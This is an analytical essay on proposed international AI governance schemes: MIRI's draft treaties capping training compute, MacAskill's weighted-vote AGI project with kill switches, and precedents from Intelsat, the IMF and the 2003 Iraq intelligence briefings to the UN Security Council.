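The organisation would also judge countries, a slow process, when the urgent question may concern a single model. It could insist that American law give an official the power to stop a dangerous training run. But if that official chose not to use the power, the organisation could only review the United States' rating while the training continued.

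## A draft treaty that halts AI development by rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, proposes a treaty that would ban all training runs above a fixed size, a much stricter approach than Trager's standards body. MIRI wants the ban because it expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Because the limit would be set in advance, governments would not vote on whether a particular model was dangerous.

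This treaty has two versions, which give power to very different states. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which looks much like a UN agency. The later one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's governance team published it in November 2025.

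### Who would decide

The ISIA would have three organs:

- The Conference of the Parties includes every member state, with one vote each. It meets at least once a year, sets policy and the budget, and elects part of the Council.
- The Executive Council has 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten go to states elected for two years by region. It approves inspections and appoints the head of the staff.
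- The Technical Secretariat is the staff, under a Director-General. It tracks chips and proposes changes to the treaty's limits.

Each Council member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, which is 8 votes if everyone takes part. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General needs a two-thirds majority. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended, six could change a limit. The ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones, which the United States, China and Russia would be very unlikely to accept.

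The coalition agreement avoids that problem by giving control to the two leading AI powers. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, though they can admit others. Both must agree to any new measure, and each can veto decisions by the staff, the Coalition Technical Body. Other countries can join the coalition and may be invited to debates, but they have no vote, and there is no Conference of the Parties.

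| Decision | ISIA draft | Coalition agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a medium-sized training run | The ISIA, with approval by default after 30 days | An American and a Chinese inspector, both in writing |
| Change a size limit | Majority of the Council | The United States and China together |
| Exempt an activity | Two thirds of the Council | The staff, unless either power vetoes it |
| Inspect a suspected site | Majority of the Council | The United States and China together |
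| Amend the treaty | Every member state | The United States and China together |

Scher and colleagues liken their Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that Board has a veto. Their better argument is that no agreement can work without the two countries that hold vetoes on the Council, and that a small Council can adapt the rules faster. But it can adapt them faster only when those two countries agree, because either one can block a change.

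### The limits

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and both texts use that number to measure a run's size. They set the same limits:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer's government must report the run in advance, and inspectors review it.
- Below 10²², anyone can train a model without asking.
- For further training of a finished model, the ban starts at 10²³.

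These limits are low. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late. The treaty instead limits the number of operations used in training, which developers can estimate beforehand and inspectors can check by monitoring the chips. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to build a superintelligence, and MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10²⁴ operations are too few. It compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead and should brake. This comparison supports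 stopping early but doesn't help determine where to set the limit.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to move every large group of chips into declared, monitored facilities. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the authors' estimate, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could pass the reporting limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

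Neither text requires anyone to decommission a model, so owners could keep running the models they already had, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, so governments could not recall them anyway.

MIRI justified this by saying the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. That assumption looks weaker after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already trained the models involved, so a ban on new training would not have stopped them. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as further training, and that this would require more invasive monitoring.

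One rule could still shut down a running system. If inspectors cannot establish that a facility's chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off. A model might therefore go offline even if nobody thought it was dangerous. The coalition agreement also allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely.

### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a French company wants to use 5 × 10²³ operations, half the legal maximum. If it plans to improve an existing model, the answer is no, because the run is five times over the limit for further training. If it is building a new model, the ISIA draft sets out this procedure:

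1. France reports the run before it begins and hands over the training code and an estimate of the operations. The agency's staff get supervised access to the training data.
2. The agency reviews the plan. It can refuse if its staff do not get enough access to the data, which is the only ground for refusal that the draft specifies.
3. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the company can start. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, and France can appeal against excessive delay.
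4. During training, the agency can ask for saved copies of the model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe.
5. Afterwards, the agency can test the finished model and use the results to reconsider the limits.

Training would take about six days on 1,000 H100 chips at the assumed efficiency. The review could therefore last five times as long as the run, and anyone who wanted to pause the run would have less than a week to notice a problem.

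The draft lets "the ISIA" refuse or pause a training run but doesn't specify which part of the ISIA decides. The decision would probably fall to the Secretariat, since 15 governments could not realistically review training code. In that case, an official could hold up a run indefinitely without any government voting on it.

Under the coalition agreement, the company can use only techniques from an approved list, and it needs written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors have no deadline, so the run cannot proceed until both respond, whereas the earlier draft allowed it to proceed if there was no response.

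France has no vote on these decisions, although both inspectors come from countries whose companies compete with French ones. The United States and China have some protection from each other, because an inspector who refused a rival's run without good reason would risk having their own country's runs refused in return. France cannot retaliate this way.

The company could also cheat. On 16 unmonitored chips, the same run would take about a year.

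### What is left to lobby over

A fixed limit has advantages over a vote on each case. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations is illegal from the first day, and no meeting or expert report is needed to establish that. A company gains nothing by arguing that its model is safe or by persuading a few governments to abstain.

The disadvantage of halting development by rule is that evidence about a particular model cannot change the result. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a rival proposal in which models above a size threshold are audited instead of banned. A network of government AI safety institutes could then pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable. This would let harmless large models through, but each decision would depend on auditors whom a developer could mislead or pressure. MIRI accepts that its treaty would ban some harmless models because it thinks allowing a single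 dangerous one could be fatal.

The fixed rule would shift lobbying to the people who define it, and success there would be worth more because a new definition applies to every developer. Under the ISIA draft, exempting one kind of activity, such as medical AI, takes two thirds of the Council, or 10 of 15 votes, but raising the limit for everyone takes only a simple majority, or 8, once the Director-General has proposed it. A company that could not win an exemption might find it easier to get the whole limit raised.

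The same weakness affects how the halt ends. Amending the ISIA draft requires every member's consent, but the Director-General and eight governments could raise its most important limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations without an amendment, which would end most of the halt.

The definition of banned research is also open to argument. The ISIA draft restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models and all research into AI beyond today's machine learning. The coalition agreement restricts only work that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This narrower definition would allow much more useful research, but officials would have to judge what counts as material.

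Under the coalition agreement, nobody can raise the limit unless the United States and China both agree. But nobody can lower it permanently without them either, and the limit would probably have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability drops to a third each year. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the improvement might be as fast as 60-fold a year. If methods improve by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit is worth:

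10²⁴ × rᵗ of today's operations

With a threefold improvement each year, a run at the legal maximum would match one of 10²⁶ of today's operations in about four years, or in a little over 13 months if the yearly improvement were 60-fold.

The ban on research is meant to slow this progress. If it fails, the Director-General can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A majority could keep the tighter limit under the ISIA draft, whereas under the coalition agreement a refusal by either Washington or Beijing would restore the old limit, even if everyone's technical staff agreed that the old limit was out of date.

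Developers can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more computing power when it answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could derail regulation based on the size of training runs. MIRI is aware of the problem. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which studies the effect on the draft's limits, was written during a MIRI fellowship and mentored by one of the agreement's authors. *Beyond the threshold* argues that fixed thresholds will always become outdated as the technology advances. That follows only if nobody updates them, which is why the Council's voting rule matters so much.

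Neither text sets an end date, and MIRI thinks the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and experts agree that the methods work. They leave the details open, and the articles of the agreement include no such test. As with the smallpox research, members could disagree indefinitely about whether the work was finished. Here, either of the two powers could prolong the halt alone, perhaps to extract a concession on another issue.

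### States outside the agreement

To make membership attractive, both texts let members buy AI chips and use them under supervision, and normally forbid sales to non-members. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing would not need every country to join. This is plausible for now because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. But a chip embargo would become less effective as training required fewer chips.

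If trade pressure fails and a member has credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence, the member may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Force is a last resort and must be proportionate. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

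The definitions broaden this power, because under both texts anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming for superintelligence. Members could therefore regard a country that had never signed as a lawful target because of a two-million-dollar training run. The proportionality rule ought to prevent an attack over so small a run, but the attacker judges proportionality first, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. A majority could condemn an unjustified strike under the ISIA draft, but under the coalition agreement the Council could not condemn an American strike unless the United States agreed.

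A treaty does not normally bind states that stay out of it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter to justify force against them, but the Charter refers to armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far the right covers a threat that has not yet appeared. They answer that governments which feared extinction would use force anyway, so clear rules would deter developers and limit abuse. This argument has some merit, since the agreement forbids using an attack to seize territory or change a government. But Iran already suspects that inspectors' findings give cover for air strikes, and a treaty that expressly linked inspections to strikes would confirm that fear for any country thinking of admitting inspectors.

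### Cheating by members

Inspectors would find large projects much more easily than small ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) points out that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a big data centre draws as much power as a town. According to the later report, groups of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, groups of 1,000 might or might not be, and groups of fewer than 100 would be difficult. MIRI concedes that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, the size at which its rules begin.

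One reader of MIRI's explanation objected that the limits should depend on what governments can enforce. The reader thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10²⁰ operations, which a single chip can perform in about a day, and that no treaty should depend on preventing that. MIRI had considered how practical monitoring would be, but gave it little weight in choosing the limits. If the reader is right about the number, the whole approach fails, because such a run is only a hundredth of the size that must be reported.

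Verifying the research ban is even harder, and Scher called it one of the plan's weak points. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and offer asylum to whistle-blowers. By one estimate, the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes this conceivable. The ISIA draft also suggested monitoring researchers' whereabouts, but the coalition agreement drops this idea.

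The most serious case would be cheating by the United States or China. Both must approve an inspection, so the suspect could block it. The suspect could also block a finding that it had broken the rules, whereas the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach without Iran's consent. Scher and colleagues expect each power to rely on its own intelligence services, and the coalition's staff would have to give both countries everything they learned. These sources might expose a secret project, but the other country could then respond only by negotiating, leaving the treaty or attacking a nuclear power.

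The paper mentions a stronger option that the agreement leaves out. The two countries could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. This would be a real shutdown power that did not depend on a vote. But it would also let either country cripple the other's AI industry during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, so neither seems likely to accept it.

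Leaving the treaty would be much harder than leaving the Whaling Commission. A state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains open to attack if it resumes banned work. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably ignore the notice period and keep its chips running. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

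### Would anyone sign?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, argues that many policies lack political will until a crisis or a near miss suddenly creates it. It describes a gradual path in which the United States and China would first agree not to use AI for certain attacks, then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

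Events since then modestly support this view. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September resembles part of the second step. But the United States still rejected global control of AI that month, so if the summer's break-ins were a near miss, they were not enough to change its position.

*Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that a similar treaty, proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. The coalition agreement depends on China even more, since nothing can happen without Beijing's consent. Eva B suggests that middle-sized countries could bypass the United States and China by using trade restrictions to press others into a system of checks like MIRI's. Like Trager's plan, this would require those countries to cut off the United States.

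Critics also fear that keeping track of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the alternative is worse, because without a halt perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their answer is persuasive if superintelligence is close. To someone who doubts that it is, the treaty would bring certain harm from surveillance in exchange for a speculative benefit.

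The proposal has less to offer the 190 or so countries other than the United States and China. It expects most to join once they understand the danger, and mentions economic sanctions for those that do not. Sanctions might make a country comply, but they would not persuade it that Washington and Beijing have any right to decide what its companies may build.

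## A joint international AGI project with weighted votes

Unlike MIRI's coalition, which would stop frontier development, the philosopher William MacAskill would continue it inside a single project owned by governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would vote in proportion to their investment. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong and offers them so that others have something concrete to criticise.

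The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training anywhere else. The draft treaty in the appendix softens this ban by letting the project approve outside runs above 10²⁷ operations if the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

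### Shares and votes

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Ownership would be divided as follows:

| Owner | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
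| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

With 52% of the vote, the United States alone decides every ordinary vote. A major decision requires two thirds, so the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, as well as the support of five other founders. The other members' 48% is too little to pass a major decision over US opposition. The nine founders together have 67%, barely enough to pass one, so if no other member supported it, any founder with more than about a third of a percentage point could defeat it.

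These figures assume that all equity carries votes, but companies' equity does not. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States by itself would have 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5% of the votes, which is more than two thirds. The same could happen at the start, before anyone has bought the 23%, unless unsold equity counts towards the total.

Under the proposal, six founders would still have to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this requirement and requires only two thirds of the votes. If governments signed it as written, the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone. The omission is probably an oversight, and easy to correct, but the missing requirement is the other eight countries' most important protection.

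### How much power a vote carries

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a member's vote changes the result. It is the share of all possible combinations of other members voting yes in which adding this member's yes vote turns a defeat into a victory.

Suppose the project has three blocs: the United States with 52 points, the other founders with 15 and everyone else with 33. Each bloc faces four possible combinations of yes and no votes from the other two. If a motion needs two thirds of the votes, the United States' vote changes the result in three of the four cases, all except the one where both other blocs vote no. The other founders' vote changes it in one case, when the United States votes yes and everyone else votes no. The bloc with 33 points also changes it in only one case, so it has no more power than the bloc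 with 15.

| Rule | United States (52) | Other founders (15) | Everyone else (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds of votes | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Two thirds of votes and six founders | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Under the full rule for major decisions, the other founders together have as much power as the United States, because neither side can pass a decision without the other. Countries outside the founding group hold a third of the votes, but those votes cannot change the outcome.

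That result depends on the eight founders voting together. If they voted separately, with equal shares, and all other members still voted as a bloc, the index would be about 18% for the United States, 18% for that bloc and 7% for each of the eight. The bloc would gain power because the United States would need its votes whenever one, two or three of the eight refused. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for allies that depend on American protection.

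### Who could stop a system

The effect on a shutdown depends on the default outcome, and therefore on whether the major decision is to halt a system or to continue it.

| What needs a major decision | Who can keep the system running | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | The United States alone, any four founders, or members with over a third of the votes | The United States and at least five other founders, with two thirds of the votes |
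| Continuing | The United States and at least five other founders, with two thirds of the votes | The United States alone, any four founders, or members with over a third of the votes |
| Neither | The United States alone | The United States alone |

MacAskill's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not when to halt a system. Stopping a training run or withdrawing a deployed model therefore seems to be an ordinary decision, which the United States could make or refuse alone. His summary refers more broadly to "deployment decisions", which might include withdrawals. If so, a withdrawal would need support from the United States and at least five other founders.

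On either reading, eight of the nine founders could change their minds about a model they had helped approve and still lack the votes to withdraw it from the market. Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so the other founders could not formally act against an American breach without American votes.

The founders could fix the first problem by approving each model for a few months at a time, so that keeping it running would require a new major decision. Four founders could then stop the model, even if together they had less than a tenth of the votes. They could misuse this power to demand something unrelated, but the United States would at least have to persuade its partners that the model was safe.

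The members could also write a fixed rule for when to halt into the project's "responsible scaling policy", which needs two thirds of the votes to pass. Companies use such policies to set out which test results require stronger safeguards or a pause. MacAskill does not say what the project's policy should contain.

### Switches outside the vote

In addition to weighted votes, MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. He wants these mainly in case the United States seizes the data centres once it has AGI. He does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand's leader could stop a system even if 98% of the votes were for keeping it.

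He also suggests encrypting the model weights and dividing the means of unlocking them among the founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the text, mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing as one way to do this. The method encodes a key in a curve and gives each founder one point on it. The curve can be chosen so that any six points are enough to recover the key but five reveal nothing about it.

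This would let four founders prevent a model from starting, because the other five could not unlock it. It would do less to stop a model already running, because the weights have to be unlocked while the chips use them. A government that controlled the building might also copy the weights during that time. The founders would need to protect the chips too, and probably require fresh approval at regular intervals.

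MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. His milder alternative is for each founding country to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would be easier to accept but much less useful for a shutdown, because the United States could keep running the model on its own chips.

### What happened at Intelsat

The model for the project is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built a network alone, but chose an international one largely to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from creating a monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

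Governments reached an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that began the project. The United States kept the negotiations small and avoided the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

Each member's vote depended on its expected use of the satellite system. UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. New members could together receive at most 17%, and the existing members' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6% (61 × 0.83).

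On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, including certain budgets, contracts and launches, it needed only 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States could then go ahead without any European support. Britain's 8.4 points alone were not quite enough.

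European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. Joining gave them access to technical information, a chance to win contracts, and a promise that members would negotiate a permanent agreement later, when everyone expected the American lead to be smaller.

The United States kept that promise, although the interim agreement would have stayed in force if the talks had failed. The new terms took effect in 1973, three years later than planned, and capped the American vote at 40%. Under United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), the board could make a substantive decision in two ways:

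- at least four governors voted for it, with two thirds of the weighted votes between them
- all but three of the governors voted for it, whatever their share of the votes

The United States could block the first route alone, since the other members had only 60% of the vote. It needed at least three other governors to block the second. A similar rule would greatly improve MacAskill's project, because the United States could no longer keep a system running if nearly every other member wanted to stop it.

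By 1996 the American stake in Intelsat had fallen to 19%, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give up control in exchange for cooperation. But AGI might help the United States resist its partners' demands, which satellites could not do.

MacAskill's draft promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI, the eight other founders might have very little left to bargain with. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away its future influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

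### The IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has used weighted voting since the 1940s. Each member contributes a quota based partly on the size of its economy, and its votes depend mainly on that quota. Amending the IMF's founding treaty requires the approval of three fifths of the members and 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block an amendment alone.

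In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to shift votes towards large developing economies, but the reform did not take effect until 2016 because the US Congress withheld its approval until December 2015. A dominant member can therefore keep its veto even when its share of the votes is far below half, if the required majority is high enough. In MacAskill's project, the United States would keep its veto over major decisions until its share fell to a third.

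The IMF's lending offers a better precedent for shutdowns. The IMF pays out most loans in instalments, and its board normally reviews the borrower's progress before releasing the next one. If the board does nothing, the money stops. The AI project could likewise require periodic approval for a model's continued use, so that the model is shut down unless the board renews it. But the IMF's board seldom holds formal votes, because members usually negotiate until they agree. That works for a loan review scheduled in advance, but could take too long when a model has escaped its test environment.

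### Is American control worth the price?

MacAskill gives the United States so much power mainly because he thinks it would not join otherwise. He compares his proposal with an American government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project. According to *Forethought series*, an introduction to the research, other countries could get most of the benefits by having a say in only a few decisions, while the United States ran the project day to day. Leaving most decisions to one country should also make the project faster.

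The first reason is plausible. The Trump administration has rejected global control of AI, but it might be much more open to a project that it largely controlled. The United States also needs Dutch chip-making machines and foreign researchers, and MacAskill suggests that its partners could threaten to withhold both. But as with Trager's standards body, these countries would be pressuring the government that protects them.

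Speed is a more doubtful advantage when deciding on a shutdown. The United States could stop a model within hours, but it could ignore everyone else's warnings just as quickly. Its partners would have a real say only before launch, when they know least about how the model will behave.

Even a weak constraint on American power would be an improvement, because other countries now have no vote on what American companies do. The founders could, for example, refuse to deploy a model that was loyal to one government or one person. MacAskill worries that a country with sole control of superintelligence could become a world dictatorship, and his rules address that danger better than they address a model that needs to be switched off.

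China is the largest omission from the founding group. MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder, but would invite it to buy equity. He also leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in making chips, partly to make Chinese membership more likely. Even if China bought the entire 23%, it could not block a major decision alone, and it would have no kill switch. It would be paying for a system that its main rival controlled, while promising not to build its own.

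If China refused, a halt would stop the project but not Chinese developers. MacAskill hopes that greater spending would give the project a large enough lead to pause for several months, but he admits that larger training runs would also bring dangerous systems closer. He would accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it, which is worthwhile only if the members use that control to stop.

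Most other countries are outside too. The founders have less than a tenth of the world's people, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. MacAskill himself calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Other countries would receive some of the profits, but only those with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. If every country were in good standing, India's free share would be about 0.9%, which is too small on its own for a seat.

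MacAskill has also become less sure that any such project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve less explosively than he had thought, and that companies will solve alignment because their customers demand it.

### Voting on one's own investment

The governments that decided whether to stop the system would also own it. The United States would receive 52% of the profits, so it would bear 52% of the income lost during a halt, and it would also have the most power to prevent one.

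California's emergency orders would be worth issuing when the probability of harm times its size, p × H, exceeded the cost of a halt, C. A country that considers only its own interests would count just its own share of each, and favour a halt when:

p × (its share of the harm) × H > (its share of the equity) × C

If the harm falls on everyone equally, each country's share of it matches its share of the world's population. The United States has about 4% of the population and would hold 52% of the equity, while India has about 18% and would hold 0.9%. Before agreeing to halt, the United States would therefore require a probability of harm more than 200 times higher than India would. Governments also care about jobs, military power and people in other countries, so the exact ratio means little. But the country with the strongest financial reason to continue would hold most of the votes.

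Intelsat's owners had a milder version of this conflict. The GAO reported that they had a financial interest in the organisation and usually controlled or influenced access to telecommunications in their own countries. The United States wanted to restructure Intelsat to increase competition. Gleason, an American telecommunications official, testified in 1997 that the talks had been slow and that many participants liked things as they were. He was defending his own government's position, but it is easy to believe that owners of a protected business resisted opening it to competition. They did not privatise Intelsat until 2001.

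Public ownership could still improve on the present arrangement. AI companies already decide whether to stop their own products, and they risk losing customers to competitors if they stop one. A short pause should cost a project with a monopoly less, because it would mostly postpone the project's income. This argument fails if a rival outside the project keeps going, which is another reason China's absence matters.

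The project could reduce the conflict by paying members a fixed return whether or not a particular model was running. It could also separate the people who measure the danger from those who manage the business. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a separate monitoring team that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. These estimates would make it harder for the owners to claim that they had not known the risk, but the owners could still decide that the profits were worth it.

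## When a vote rests on a briefing

Few governments could test a frontier model themselves, so most members of an AI body would have to base their votes on briefing material (reports, test results and testimony). Whoever prepares that material could decide the outcome before the meeting starts. The best-documented example of this risk is from 2003, when the UN Security Council heard two conflicting accounts of Iraq's weapons within nine days. Later inquiries traced many of the false claims to their sources.

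### What the Security Council heard about Iraq

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to show that it had given up its banned weapons. Inspectors then returned in two teams. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, while UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq was hiding such weapons from the inspectors. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and said he had "solid sources" for every statement (*U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, 2003). Blix reported on more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, presented his findings on 7 March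 in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

| Subject | Powell | The inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | A stockpile of 100 to 500 tons | A few empty munitions, but large amounts unaccounted for |
| Biological weapons | At least seven mobile factories | No weapons found |
| Aluminium tubes | For enriching uranium, according to most American experts | Probably for rockets |
| Munitions depot at Taji | Cleared just before an inspection | Movements may have been routine |
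| Al Samoud 2 missile | Exceeds the permitted range | Exceeds the permitted range |

Powell was right about the missile. At Taji, his analysts had identified a truck as a decontamination vehicle, a sign of chemical weapons. A later photograph showed inspectors arriving and the truck gone, so he suspected that someone had tipped Iraq off. Blix pointed out that the two photographs were taken several weeks apart, and said his teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew about any inspection in advance.

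Powell argued that Iraq would not need such precise tubes for rockets. The IAEA studied the design papers, purchase records and committee minutes and found a mundane explanation that no photograph could have revealed. Iraqi engineers had copied the measurements from a few imported rockets before 1987, then changed the specifications as the project struggled.

Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but he gave no such warning about the mobile factories. Blix was more careful. Iraq had not accounted for about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and he told members neither to assume that it existed nor to rule it out. His briefing was more accurate than Powell's, but less useful to anyone who wanted a clear reason to act.

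### The forged uranium documents

Several governments had also given the IAEA documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. Powell left this claim out of his speech, although President Bush had told Congress eight days earlier that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

The IAEA compared the documents with genuine letters from Niger's government, checking their form, contents and signatures. It concluded they were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. Some flaws were obvious. One letter dated October 2000 bore the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years, according to unnamed sources quoted by CNN (2003).

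Four days after ElBaradei's report, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the finding. The memo added that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over in February. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that State Department analysts had thought the documents were probably fake as early as October 2002. It also reports that a Senate committee later criticised the CIA for taking so long to obtain and examine them.

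The IAEA was able to expose the forgery without secret technology because it had the documents themselves, genuine ones to compare them with, and no stake in the answer. An AI body that received only a summary of a developer's tests could not make an equivalent check.

### How one source became several

The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

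The claim about mobile factories was the clearest example. Powell cited four human sources, but almost all the intelligence came from one man, code-named Curveball. He had supplied about 100 reports on the subject, and two other sources had supplied one each. The agencies had already judged another source's account to be a fabrication, but they still included it in their joint assessment of October 2002.

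Curveball was an Iraqi who asked for asylum in Germany in 1999. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes how German intelligence questioned him and passed reports to American military intelligence, which passed them to the CIA. His words went from Arabic and English into German and then back into English. The only American official who had met him had doubts about him.

In April 2002 a foreign intelligence service also warned the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of people who make things up. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them, and they took years of fruitless searches as a sign that the factories were well hidden. The searches no longer tested whether the factories existed, because no finding could have changed the analysts' minds.

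At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer argued that the agency should not rely on Curveball, but a weapons analyst disagreed. The memo summarising the discussion played down the officer's doubts. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, says he warned the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet remembers the call but denies that Drumheller warned him.

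The Commission found that the doubts never reached Powell, whose team had spent days at CIA headquarters checking each item in the speech. He had far better access to the evidence than the Council's other members. An AI body's staff could be just as careful and still mislead its members in good faith if they received a developer's conclusions without the testers' reservations.

The Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and they believed what they reported. A later Senate inquiry examined the separate question of whether politicians had overstated it. The inquiry compared their speeches with hundreds of intelligence documents from the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. One senator says in the Congressional Record that the inquiry found the administration had repeatedly presented unsubstantiated intelligence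 as fact. This is his summary, but it fits Powell's account of the mobile factories.

### Why better facts did not stop the war

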